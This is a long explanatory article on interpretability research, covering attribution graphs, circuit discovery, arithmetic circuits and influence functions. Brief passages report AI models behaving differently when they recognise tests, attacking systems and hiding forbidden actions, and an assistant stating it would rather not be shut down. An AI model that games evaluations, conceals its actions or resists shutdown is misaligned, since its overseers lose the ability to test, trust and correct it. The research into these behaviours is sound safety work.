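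Error terms can hide the cause of a decision. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku for malicious software in a prompt with scrambled spelling and capitals, and the model refused. Almost every part of the graph on the scrambled words was an error term, so they couldn't tell what triggered the refusal. The transcoder's training data contained little text like this. Failing on unusual text is a serious weakness for safety work, where unusual prompts are often the ones that matter.

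Sometimes a decision depends on a feature being inactive. Haiku has "can't answer" features, and features for familiar names suppress them. To explain why the model invents a fact about someone, a researcher needs to know why the "can't answer" features were off, but the graph contains only active features. The researchers found the "can't answer" features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented person, Michael Batkin. This method works well when somebody already suspects what is missing.

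### Other groups repeat the work

Several groups rebuilt the method within months, according to a joint review on Neuronpedia by Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and researchers from five organisations. Participants in Anthropic's fellowship programme released Circuit Tracer, a free tool for open models with about 1 to 4 billion parameters. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, wrote another, and Goodfire used its own version to study how GPT-2 compares numbers. By the time of the review, people had generated more than 7,000 graphs on Neuronpedia.

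These groups reproduced many of Anthropic's findings. Their graphs generally made sense but had gaps and some parts that nobody could interpret. In many cases, error terms still blocked the path to the important circuits. *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights July 25* (2025), a digest of safety research, similarly reports that the graphs replicate across models but explain only a minority of prompts. Most of the replications used small models, whose behaviour is also simpler, so they confirm that the method works on other models but not that it works on models larger than Haiku.

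A replacement model can imitate the original more closely without explaining more of it. In one experiment in the review, researchers trained transcoders for GPT-2 further to bring the replacement model's probabilities closer to the original's. The KL divergence between the two, which is 0 for identical distributions, fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the share of influence that led back to the prompt also fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705.

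Lindsey and colleagues also point out that a graph records what happened on a single prompt. It can show how the model gets from Dallas to Austin, but not how it stores state capitals in general. To learn that, researchers have to compare many graphs to find what they have in common.

### Searching without interventions

Researchers also look for general circuits by analysing many prompts at once. The usual methods replace the activation of one part of the model with its value on a different prompt and measure the effect on the output. Testing every connection this way is slow, and impractical with dictionaries of many thousands of features. Faster versions estimate the effects from gradients, but they still run calculations backwards through the whole model for every prompt.

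Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, propose a cheaper method called CircuitLasso. It runs the model forward once on each prompt, records the activations, and then predicts each later feature z from the earlier features x₁ to xₙ. The weights a₁ to aₙ are those that minimise

‖z − (a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + aₙxₙ)‖² + λ · (|a₁| + |a₂| + … + |aₙ|)

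The first term is the prediction error over all the recorded examples. The second is the "lasso" penalty, which sets most of the weights to exactly zero. Each nonzero weight counts as a connection, and the order of the layers determines its direction.

Yin and colleagues tested the method on 17 tasks from a benchmark of small transformers with known circuits. The score is the number of differences between the circuit a method finds and the true one.

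| Method | Average differences from the true circuit | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| CircuitLasso | 3.16 | 16.3 seconds |
| Best gradient-based method | 2.98 | 49.1 seconds |
| Older gradient-based method | 3.61 | 33.7 seconds |

CircuitLasso was about as accurate as the best alternative and took a third of the time. Four fifths of its errors were missed connections rather than false ones.

The method's main weakness is that it finds features that vary together, whether or not one influences the other. In GPT-2 small, it connected a feature for hunger and thirst with a feature for words ending in "-self". Yin and colleagues call this a spurious correlation and suspect that it arises because the two features occur in the same sentences. Suppressing the hunger feature would test whether it influences the other, but that requires returning to interventions, at least for the most important connections.

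Yin and colleagues also applied the method to Gemma 2, an open model from Google, in its 9-billion-parameter version. A classifier had to predict people's professions from their biographies after training on examples in which profession and gender were correlated. They used regression to find relevant features, removed those related to gender and retrained the classifier. This took 125 seconds and gave 96.9% accuracy, compared with 1,056 seconds and 96.0% for an intervention-based method. The times don't include a person's work interpreting the features, and a simpler probe reached 95.0%. The experiment also used features from only one layer, so it provides little evidence about whether a decision can be followed through the whole model. They have traced a full circuit only in GPT-2 small.

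### Reading concepts halfway through

If the model places Dallas in Texas before answering, something like "Texas" should be present in its middle layers. Researchers can look for such words directly with the Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced in 2026 and Shone and Dunlap used on neurons. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a calculation changes when each input changes slightly. The lens averages these tables over many token positions to produce one fixed linear map for each layer. Applying the map to an activation vector from that layer gives words for the concepts the vector represents. On the Dallas prompt, a successful reading of the middle layers would include "Texas", even though the model never writes it.

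According to *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of May and June*, Gurnee and colleagues found that models hold a few such concepts at a time in a kind of workspace and use them to reason over several steps. They distinguish this from more automatic processing, which bypasses the workspace. The lens is much easier to use than an attribution graph because its output is a short list of words for each layer. But finding "Texas" in layer 20 doesn't show which earlier parts of the model put it there.

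Averaging is also a weak point, because some token positions produce very noisy values that count as much as the others (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026, *Circuits Updates*). Suppose one number in the activation vector changes the score of "Texas" by 2.1, 1.9 and 2.0 at three positions, and by −6.0 at a fourth, noisy one. The average is zero, so the lens would treat that number as irrelevant to "Texas".

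Their improved J++ lens sorts the activations in each layer into clusters and calculates a separate table for each cluster. It then combines the tables using learned weights, which mostly discard the clusters that give poor readings. In the example, dropping the fourth position would restore the average to 2.0. The lens also calculates the tables using a method another group developed to make readings of early layers more accurate, and it filters out words that appear spuriously. Ayonrinde and Lindsey report that it finds the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original, though they present the result as preliminary.

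### Should researchers still try to explain whole networks?

Attribution graphs came from a plan to break a network into understandable parts and explain everything it does in terms of those parts. Two leading teams have since made that plan a lower priority.

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) explains why its team stopped aiming for complete reverse-engineering. The team was disappointed with progress, including its own. Dictionaries of features leave large errors that show no sign of disappearing, and most existing methods work poorly on the behaviour that now matters most, which involves large models, long chains of reasoning and tool use. Interventions can also mislead, because when a researcher switches off one part of a model, later parts sometimes compensate and make an important part seem unimportant.

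A team at Google DeepMind argues that researchers can solve an important problem with a very incomplete understanding of the model. Its favourite example is Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests had fallen to 0% because it had become better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers took the model's activations and subtracted a direction associated with this recognition, the rate rose to about 8%. The most effective direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. The Google DeepMind team recommends trying the simplest method first and judging all research by concrete tasks, such as finding a goal that someone has hidden in a model.

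The team calls the ambitious approach one bet among several and says it can't rule out success with more time. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, seems more pessimistic in an interview with Robert Wiblin. Wiblin summarises Nanda's view as being that the most ambitious vision is "probably dead".

Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's work on the GPT-4 dictionary, defends that vision in a personal capacity in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. Gao compares research based on behaviour to finding a software bug by printing out a few values at a time. Each experiment gives a little information and can mislead, whereas a debugger shows the program's actual state. Seeing that state matters most when two explanations predict the same behaviour, for example when a model may be scheming. Gao also expects future AI systems to be very different from today's. A fix that works for unknown reasons may stop working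 without warning, but someone who understands why it works has a better chance of anticipating the failure.

Gao cites circuits for simple language tasks as evidence of progress. A well-known circuit from 2022 contained more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels, and didn't cover the feed-forward parts. Gao's team can now explain behaviour of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, but they did this by training new models with very few connections, not by explaining an existing one. Gao thinks the method could extend to existing models and hopes first for a fully interpretable GPT-1, a 2018 model that is far from the ones companies use today.

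Both sides want measurable progress but disagree about what to measure. Google DeepMind's team says it spent much of 2024 improving the trade-off between reconstruction error and sparsity, and learned little about whether dictionaries were useful. Gao favors stricter measures of understanding, such as replacing a model's activations with ones predicted from written descriptions, though he concedes that every current method scores zero on the strictest tests. A commenter on his essay objects that no person could hold all the detail a model has absorbed from the world, and that an answer about any one part is uncertain unless someone has ruled out hidden structure elsewhere. This is a good argument against complete understanding, but it doesn't rule out understanding models much better than we do now.

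Judging interpretability only by how well it performs on tasks also has drawbacks. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a forum post, argues that methods that look inside a model then have to compete with methods that don't and that need fewer resources. The methods that win will be good at the task but need not explain anything. Another reader of Gao's essay worries that developers who use a signal from inside a model to correct its behaviour will teach it to hide that signal. A deeper understanding might let them fix the cause instead.

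Anthropic's interpretability team announced its own change of priorities on 3 December 2026. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team used to focus mainly on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks, but now favours research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It is also studying how models think at other levels of abstraction. The reasons Lindsey gives first are more about urgency than disappointment. Models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what led to this. Newer models also solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so their written output may reveal less. Gao had named Anthropic's circuit tracing as one of the main routes to full understanding, but the team that developed it now puts much of its effort elsewhere.

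## Which tasks are easiest and hardest to explain?

The easiest decisions to explain come from models that predict one outcome from a table of data, which are much simpler than language models. Researchers can also state in one sentence how a small language model picks the right name in a certain kind of sentence, but nobody can explain so briefly how a model writes a page of fiction.

### Decisions on tables of data

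A lender's table might have a row for each applicant and columns for income, debts and missed payments. Every column already has a meaning, so nobody has to discover the features, and the output is a yes or no. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, has argued since 2019 that people should stop explaining complex models for high-stakes decisions of this kind and use simple ones instead, because these are usually about as accurate. Her best-known example is a short list of rules that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. On records from Florida, it was about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial risk score used in US courts.

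The list can be as accurate as COMPAS without explaining it. If each is right about 65 out of 100 people, but they make mistakes about different people, their predictions differ for 70. Rudin offers such lists as replacements, which works only where someone can find a short list that is accurate enough. Critics doubt that this extends to images and text, where a single pixel or token means little by itself. Even with tabular data, a lender who makes millions of decisions may care about a small loss of accuracy.

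People who want to keep the complex model can fit a decision tree to it. They run the network on many cases, some invented, and train the tree to reproduce the network's answers instead of the real outcomes. In the 1990s, Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik wrote a program called Trepan that did this. A larger tree can usually match the network's answers more often, but it soon becomes too long to read. A tree that sorts each case using four yes-or-no questions has at most 16 rules. Ten questions allow up to 1,024 rules, and twenty allow more than a million. The problem is far worse for language models, since a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows more than 10²⁵ different prompts of only five tokens.

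### Choosing the right name

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, explained how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "Mary and John went to the store, and John gave a drink to". A simple method gives the right answer: list the names, remove any that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. The researchers found three main groups of attention heads that carry out roughly these steps:

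- At the second "John", some heads detect that the name has occurred before and record where.
- At the end of the sentence, a second group picks up this information and steers later heads away from "John".
- The last group attends to "Mary" and copies the name to the output.

To find these heads, they replaced each head's output, one at a time, with its output on a sentence with three unrelated names, and measured how far the score of "Mary" fell relative to "John". The complete circuit has 26 heads in seven groups. In the full model, the right name's score is on average 3.56 higher than the wrong name's, which makes the right name about 35 times as probable. When the outputs of all other heads are replaced with averages, the circuit keeps 87% of that difference in score.

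The circuit still leaves out something the model can use. When the researchers switched off the heads that copy the name, the lead fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. They added these backup heads to the circuit, then ran a stricter test in which they removed the same heads from the circuit and the full model and compared the two. Random removals affected both about equally. But when a program searched for the removals that would produce the largest difference, the two differed by up to 3.09, or 87% of the original lead. The researchers also didn't explain the feed-forward layers, although the model can't do the task if all but the first are switched off.

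The explanation predicted a new kind of error. If the model works by detecting repeated names, repeating "Mary" should cause mistakes. When both names appeared twice, GPT-2 small gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% normally. When another "John" was added instead, the rate was 0.4%. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found this weakness without knowing the circuit, but few explanations of language models have passed even this test.

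### Addition on a clock

Modular addition, in which numbers start again after a fixed limit as hours do, is the task researchers have explained most completely. They did this in tiny transformers trained only on that task. According to *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025), a 2022 study found that one-layer transformers learn to solve unseen sums when they represent numbers as points on a circle. In 2023, Neel Nanda and others described the method these networks use, now known as the Clock algorithm.

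On a 12-hour clock, each hour is 30 degrees. To add 8 and 6, the network represents them by the cosines and sines of 240 and 180 degrees, which are (−0.5, −0.87) and (−1, 0). It can then combine them with two school formulas:

cos(α + β) = cos α · cos β − sin α · sin β

sin(α + β) = sin α · cos β + cos α · sin β

The result is (0.5, 0.87), the point at 60 degrees, which represents 2 o'clock. The network needs no separate step to start again after 12, because positions on a circle repeat after a full turn.

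Even this explanation is incomplete because, as Kantamneni and Tegmark note, Nanda's team could not isolate the step that combines the two angles. Other one-layer transformers use a different method, which researchers named the Pizza algorithm, and a 2024 study found that their feed-forward parts perform a kind of numerical integration. Two networks can therefore give the same answer to every sum and still need different explanations.

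### Arithmetic as a collection of rules of thumb

Large language models learn arithmetic as a by-product of predicting text. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) argue that the models combine many narrow rules of thumb rather than memorising the answers or following a general method. The researchers studied Llama 3 (8 and 70 billion parameters), Pythia (6.9 billion) and GPT-J (6 billion). In prompts such as "226 - 68 =", every number was a single token, so the models had to produce the whole answer at once.

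A few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position. Neurons in the later feed-forward parts then raise the scores of possible answers. For example, one neuron in layer 24 of the smaller Llama is active on subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of numbers in that range. Suppose a second neuron raises the scores of numbers ending in 8, and a third raises those of numbers between 130 and 165. 158 is the only number whose score all three raise, so the model can find the answer without any one neuron calculating it exactly.

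In the smaller Llama, the circuit accounts for 96% of the right answer's score, measured from a baseline in which every component is replaced by its average. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, are enough to keep this percentage high. The researchers matched 91% of the most important neurons to at least one type of rule, such as "the first number is even" or "the result lies in a certain range". A neuron counted as a match if more than 60% of the sums that activated it most overlapped with the sums covered by the rule, so the 91% is the share of neurons that roughly fit some rule. This figure has the same weakness as the n-gram rules in Nguyen's study, because the researchers drew up the rule types after looking at the neurons.

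Switching neurons off gives better evidence. When Nikankin and colleagues removed all neurons of one type, accuracy fell by an average of 29 points, from about 95%, on the sums to which that type's rule applies, and by less on other sums. They also chose neurons for each sum using only the rules that should apply to it. In Pythia, removing 25 of these neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero.

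The rules are less useful for predicting mistakes. The researchers compared 50 sums that the smaller Llama solved with 50 that it got wrong. On average, more neurons' rules applied to the sums it got wrong. The neurons' combined effect in favour of the right answer was slightly weaker on those sums, but the list of rules doesn't show this.

### Arithmetic as rotation

Kantamneni and Tegmark found signs of the Clock algorithm in GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, using sums of two numbers below 100. They describe the model's representation of a number a as

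helix(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), …]

Each of the four periods T (2, 5, 10 and 100) has one cosine and one sine. C is a table of weights that turns these nine values into an activation vector. As a increases, the first value grows steadily while each pair moves around a circle, like a point climbing a spiral staircase.

To test this, they gave GPT-J a sum with the wrong first number and then inserted the activation for the right one. This raised the score of the right answer by 8.34. Inserting the helix instead raised it by 7.21, or 86% as much, while a polynomial of the same size raised it by only 3.09. The helix worked less well for multiplying by 1.5, where it produced 66% of the full effect and did worse than a standard statistical summary of the same size. GPT-J must represent something else about numbers that helps with multiplication.

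Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found circles with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 in Llama 3.1 8B. Circles like these can add numbers by adding their angles. In 18 + 4, for example, each unit is 36 degrees on the circle with period 10, so 18 is at 288 degrees (after one full turn) and 4 is at 144. The angles add up to 432 degrees, or 72 after another full turn, which is the position of 2, the last digit of the answer. The circle with period 2 shows only that the answer is even, and the one with period 100 puts it at 79.2 degrees, the position of 22.

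A simple way to combine the circles is to score each possible answer by how close it lies to the result on each circle. In the table, closeness is the cosine of the angle between the answer and the result, which is 1 when they coincide and −1 when they are opposite.

| Possible answer | Period 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6.00 |
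| 23 | −1 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 3.06 |
| 32 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 3.12 |
| 42 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 3.50 |

The largest circle alone hardly distinguishes 22 from 23. Without the smallest one, the lead of 22 over 23 would shrink from 2.94 to 0.94. Similarly, when Feucht and colleagues switched off two neurons in Llama that track whether a sum is odd or even, probability moved from the right answer to its neighbours.

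Twenty-eight neurons, about 0.2% of layer 18, do most of that layer's addition. Switching them off reduced accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the layer's other neurons reduced it only to 86%. The 28 neurons fall into groups, each working on the circle for one period.

These neurons partly reconcile the two accounts. A neuron that fires when the result is odd follows a rule of thumb in Nikankin's terms, and is also part of the circle with period 2. Rules about ranges, such as 150 to 180, are harder to reconcile. The accounts differ less over the parts than over whether their combination counts as an algorithm.

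Neither account fully explains how a model combines two angles. The Clock formulas require multiplication, and Llama's neurons multiply two readings of the residual stream. In questions about months, weekdays and hours, about 17 of the 28 neurons take one reading mainly from one number and the other mainly from the second, as the formulas suggest. But in ordinary sums, each reading mixes both numbers.

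### Six months after August

To answer "What month is six months after August?", Llama first calculates 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February, rather than counting around the circle of twelve on which it represents the months. Feucht and colleagues showed this by taking the relevant part of the activations from such questions and inserting it into ordinary sums. In over 60% of cases the model output the expected number, such as 14, or that number plus 100. It never output a month. The extra 100 is expected because the periods of all six number circles divide 100, so 14 and 114 occupy the same positions.

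The same test showed where some of the model's mistakes occur. Llama gives the wrong month for "twenty months after October", for example. When the researchers inserted activations from questions it had got wrong, the correct sum (30 in this example) appeared 63% of the time. The model could often add correctly but failed to convert the sum to a month. Researchers still don't know how it makes this conversion, and the study covers only this model.

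### Carrying the one

Schoolchildren add 17 and 25 by adding 7 and 5, writing 2 and carrying 1. In *MIB*, a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) tested whether models do the same. They looked for a part of the activations that represents the carried 1, and replaced it with its value from 30 + 47, where nothing is carried. If they had found the right part, the model should now answer 32 instead of 42. At best, the output matched such predictions 65% of the time in Llama 3.1 8B and 44% in Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters. Better methods may raise these figures, since later entries that used non-linear methods did substantially better on the half of the benchmark that includes this test, according to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025).

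Models may also represent the carry in a way that a yes-or-no variable can't capture. *The Shape of Addition* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied how Qwen3-4B, which writes answers one digit at a time, adds three ten-digit numbers. The paper proposes that the model estimates the carry as a continuous quantity and then rounds it down. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens digits add up to 14 and the units digits to 11, so the quantity carried into the hundreds is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51, which the model rounds down to 1. If the quantity were 1.99, a small error could push the estimate to 2.01, and the model would carry 2 and write a digit one too high.

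Errors in Qwen cluster where the quantity is close to a whole number. Wen and colleagues could often recover the right digit from the activations even when the model wrote the wrong one, and they used this to correct some answers. This account predicts which sums the model is likely to get wrong, and by how much, better than the rules of thumb do.

Understanding how a model represents numbers doesn't guarantee that its method works on longer numbers. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) describes a small Llama model (1 billion parameters) trained further on arithmetic. The model represents numbers on circles, but its accuracy collapses when numbers have more digits than those in training, and better internal representations did not prevent this.

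### Recalling facts

An addition problem contains all the information needed to solve it, but to answer a question about a capital city, a model must recall what it stored in training. Researchers have traced parts of how GPT-2 small recalls capital cities, but several mechanisms can contribute to one answer, and they know much less about how a model's parameters store a particular fact.

MIB allows a rough comparison with other tasks, because it includes multiple-choice science questions from school exams. For each task, a program ranks the connections in a model by importance. The researchers keep only the top 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5% and so on up to 100%, and measure how much of the model's preference for the right answer survives. The score is the average distance from full preservation across these sizes. For example, the score would be 0.18 if none of the preference survived with less than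 18% of the connections and all of it survived with 18% or more.

| Task | Best score for Llama 3.1 8B (0 is perfect) |
|---|---|
| Choosing the right name | 0.01 |
| Addition and subtraction | 0.00 |
| Multiple choice, answer stated in the prompt | 0.09 |
| Easy science questions | 0.11 |
| Harder science questions | 0.18 |
| Connections ranked at random, any task | 0.74 to 0.75 |

This order is roughly what we might expect, but it differs in other models. In Gemma 2, for example, easy science questions score 0.04, almost as good as the 0.03 for names. The scores measure only how compactly a program can locate a task in the model. Researchers still disagree about how models do arithmetic, even though its score is nearly perfect.

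The benchmark also tests a simple explanation of multiple choice, in which the model first finds the position of the right answer and then retrieves the letter there. The best method matched the predictions for the position 84% of the time in Llama and 88% in Gemma on easy science questions. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better than plain neurons. But the explanation doesn't cover how the model identifies the right answer, which is the part that requires recall.

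### Olympiad problems and open-ended writing

A model may write thousands of tokens before solving an olympiad problem, and each token depends on those before it. Nobody has produced a full mechanistic explanation of such a solution. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) proposed a competition with a more modest goal. Participants receive a problem and a model that has solved it, and must predict whether the model will still succeed when the problem changes in certain ways. They may use the model's activations and weights as well as its outputs. The organisers planned to use 180 problems and at least eight of the strongest models from the AI Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for AI systems.

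Some changes to a problem, such as new variable names, typing errors or irrelevant extra sentences, shouldn't affect whether a model solves it. But GPT-5.2's accuracy on a single problem fell from 100% to 60% after a rephrasing, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell from 60% to 30% on a single problem after typing errors. Because the organisers picked these examples, they show that a correct answer can depend on the wording, but not how often this happens.

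Early results suggest that the task is hard. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, while a classifier that reads the activations at the last token of the problem reached 58%, and one that uses signs of the model's confidence while it reasons reached 69%. Both figures come from a small sample and one model with 8 billion parameters, with margins of error of about 8 and 10 points. The second classifier measures how sure the model is, which may predict failure without explaining it. Even a perfect competition entry would show only which solutions are fragile. The competition's workshop takes place on 11 December 2026, according to the Fields Model Initiative's *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* website.

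Open-ended writing is harder still to explain, partly because it has no single right answer to measure against. Researchers have used attribution graphs to show that Claude 3.5 Haiku can choose a rhyming word before it writes the line that ends with it. This explains one word of a poem, but not its subject, tone or other words.

### Why some tasks are easier

Researchers who already know a correct method for a task can test whether the model uses it, but the model may use a different one. The obvious method for the name task was close to the model's, but the school method for addition is a poor match for what networks do. Few people would have guessed that networks use circles to add.

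The number of separate mechanisms probably matters more. The name circuit consists of a few kinds of attention head, while arithmetic in Llama involves thousands of neurons. About 45% of the neurons that are important for each operation matter only for that operation, so an explanation of addition covers only part of subtraction. Explanations also may not apply to other models. When Wang and colleagues looked briefly at GPT-2 medium, some of the heads with a direct effect on the answer didn't attend to either name. Rai and colleagues point out that if circuits aren't shared between models, researchers will have to explain each new model largely from scratch.

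Tasks with more steps take more work to explain. The question about August needs only two steps, addition and conversion, and researchers have explained one of them. An olympiad solution can have hundreds, and at many of those steps the model also has to decide what to try next.

Researchers have also tended to choose tasks that looked easy to explain. Wang and colleagues picked theirs partly because it "admits an interpretable algorithm". *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) used the same task and small model because answers are easy to score and earlier work provides a circuit for comparison. Kantamneni and Tegmark studied only sums with single-token answers, and focused on GPT-J because its neurons are simpler than Llama's. Most of these studies also leave out prompts the model gets wrong. High coverage on such tasks is therefore weak evidence about a model's other decisions.

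Mueller and colleagues tried to counter this by deliberately choosing two kinds of question that few researchers had studied. Llama's scores are worse on both than on names and arithmetic, as we would expect if researchers had started with the easy cases. But the new questions may just be harder, and four tasks are too few to tell.

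## Can an output be traced to particular training examples?

Circuits show what a model does with a prompt, but not where it learned to do it. Training data attribution tries to estimate which training examples led a model to give a certain output. The explanation consists of ordinary documents, which people can read without knowing about neurons or features. A developer who knew which pages a model had learned a false claim from could delete them before the next training run.

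### Retraining without one document

The ideal test is to train a model, remove one document from the training data, train again with everything else unchanged, and compare the probabilities the two models assign to the output. Researchers call this leave-one-out retraining. Testing every document in a set of one billion would take a billion extra training runs.

Even a developer who could complete those runs might get misleading results. If ten pages state an obscure fact and a model can learn it from any three of them, removing a single page changes nothing. The test then gives every page an effect of zero, although the model knows the fact only because of these pages. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) point out in *Under the Influence* that leave-one-out results are also very sensitive to randomness in training, so two models may differ for reasons that have little to do with the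 missing document.

### Estimating the effect from gradients

Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. Statisticians have used them since the 1970s to study how single observations affect an estimate, and Koh and Liang brought them to deep learning in 2017. For a model trained on N examples, the estimated effect of adding one more copy of example z is

change in f ≈ −(1/N) · ∇f · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z)

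Here f is the output under study, usually the log-probability of the model's answer. Reversing the sign gives the effect of removing z. The formula has three parts:

- ∇L(z) is the gradient of the example. It has one number for each parameter, which gives the rate at which the loss on z rises as that parameter increases. Training on z moves the parameters the opposite way, hence the minus sign.
- H is the curvature matrix, or Hessian, of the average training loss. Where the loss curves steeply, the other examples hold the parameters in place. Multiplying by the inverse, H⁻¹, therefore shrinks movement in steep directions and enlarges it in flat ones.
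- ∇f is the gradient of the output, which converts the movement of the parameters into a change in f.

Suppose, for example, that a model has a single parameter θ, which is also its output, and that its loss on a number y is ½(y − θ)². Training it on 2, 4 and 9 sets θ to their average, 5. The gradient of the loss on the 9 is 5 − 9 = −4, and the curvature and the gradient of the output are both 1. The formula therefore predicts that removing the 9 lowers the output by 4/3, to 3.67, whereas retraining without it gives 3. The estimate is poor because the 9 is a third of the data. With 1,000 examples and the same gap of 4 between the removed example and the average, the formula gives a drop of 0.004000 and retraining gives 0.004004.

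### What large models force researchers to approximate

The derivation assumes that training ended at a single best setting of the parameters. Developers of language models stop training earlier, and many settings may work equally well, which would leave H without an inverse. To fix this, researchers usually replace H with a version that has no negative curvature and add a small constant, called damping.

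Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) explain in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* that these repairs change what the formula measures. It now approximates how the finished model would shift if training example z received extra weight while a penalty kept the model's parameters and outputs close to their current values. It no longer approximates full retraining, and they expect it to miss larger changes during training, such as the formation of a complex circuit.

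Large models require further shortcuts because H has a row and a column for every parameter. For a model with 70 billion parameters, H would have about 5 × 10²¹ entries. Grosse and colleagues used a method called EK-FAC, which treats layers as independent and builds each weight matrix's part of H mainly from two much smaller tables. In Apertus 70B, for example, a feed-forward matrix that connects 8,192 numbers to 43,008 neurons has 352 million weights. Its part of H would have 124 quadrillion entries, while the two tables together have 1.9 billion.

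They also ignored the attention parameters and the later training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. EK-FAC agreed well with slower methods, but they could check it only on small networks and a language model with 810 million parameters, and only against the modified target, not against retraining.

### A gradient for every document

A gradient has one number for each of the model's parameters. At two bytes per number, one gradient of a 70-billion-parameter model takes up 140 gigabytes, so storing one for each of a billion documents would take 140 exabytes. The alternative is to recompute the gradients for every output under study. Grosse and colleagues estimated that a single search of the whole training text would then cost as much as pretraining, which meant millions of dollars in 2023.

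Projection reduces storage by replacing each gradient with a much shorter list of numbers, each a random weighted sum of the original entries. Comparing the short lists gives roughly the same results as comparing the full gradients. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) used lists of 65,536 numbers in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*. At that length, the 140 exabytes shrink to about 131 terabytes.

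The projection can itself be a burden, because a full table of random weights would be 65,536 times as large as the model. Chang and colleagues avoided this by applying two small tables to each weight matrix. Zhang and Amiri (2025), in *Toward Efficient Influence Function*, kept only a random selection of the gradient's entries. This worked about as well as random projection for finding mislabelled examples in the training data of a small text classifier.

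Low-rank storage works because, for each token, the gradient of a weight matrix is the product of two vectors, one for the matrix's inputs and one for its outputs. For the five tokens of "The capital of France is", the gradient of the Apertus matrix can therefore be stored exactly in 5 × (8,192 + 43,008) = 256,000 numbers instead of 352 million. For texts longer than about 6,900 tokens, the full matrix is smaller. *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes software that chooses the more efficient form for each layer and operation. Using four GPUs, the software ran three attribution methods on models of up to 110 billion parameters. The test shows that attribution for such a model fits on modest hardware, but each run covered only 512 passages, not the model's whole training text.

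Researchers can also reduce computation by preselecting documents. In some experiments, Grosse and colleagues calculated gradients only for the 10,000 passages that shared the most distinctive words with the prompt and answer. This filter misses any influential passage that is related in theme but shares few words with them, so the team also searched at least 10 million unfiltered passages. They compared each passage with many outputs at once so that they had to compute its gradient only once.

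### From shared words to shared themes

Grosse and colleagues used these methods to study four models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters, and found that influence becomes more abstract as models grow. In one dialogue, an AI assistant says it would prefer not to be shut down. For the smallest model, the most influential passages only share words with the dialogue, such as "continue" and "existing". For the largest, the most influential passage is a scene from a novel in which a spaceship's computer asks why its crew must leave.

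Another answer rejects a proposed trade between helpfulness and harmlessness because it would cause a "race to the bottom". The 810-million-parameter model's example is a passage about parody that contains the same phrase. The 52-billion-parameter model's example discusses how to stop a cleaning robot from damaging the floor. According to their influence scores, adding one more copy of the parody passage to the training data would roughly double the small model's probability of giving the whole answer, while adding a copy of the robot passage would raise the large model's probability by about 13%.

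The answers came from a larger assistant that had received further training, but the analysis used smaller, pretrained models. The passages can help explain why a pretrained model rates such an answer as plausible, but not why the assistant gave it. The finding about abstraction is also based largely on people reading selected examples.

Influence was surprisingly sensitive to word order. A passage had a significant effect only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the answer. So although "Paris is the capital of France" states the right fact, it should do little to help a model complete "The capital of France is", because "Paris" comes first.

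### Tracing facts through a whole training text

Chang and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 365 million web passages, or 160 billion tokens. They stored a projected gradient for each passage, which took 87 terabytes, so that they could search all of the training data. Their method, TrackStar, rescales all gradients to the same length so that long passages don't dominate. They used it to trace 5,415 facts, such as which country a college is in.

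They judged the passages in two ways. First, they used a separate language model to check whether any of the top ten stated the fact. Second, they tested whether a passage affected the model by training the finished model for one more step on that passage alone and measuring the change in the probability of the right answer.

| Search method | Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten | Average rise in the right answer's probability |
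|---|---|---|
| Shared words (BM25) | 84.5% | 0.83 points |
| Similar meaning (Gecko) | 82.6% | 0.54 points |
| Influence (TrackStar) | 51.5% | 2.11 points |

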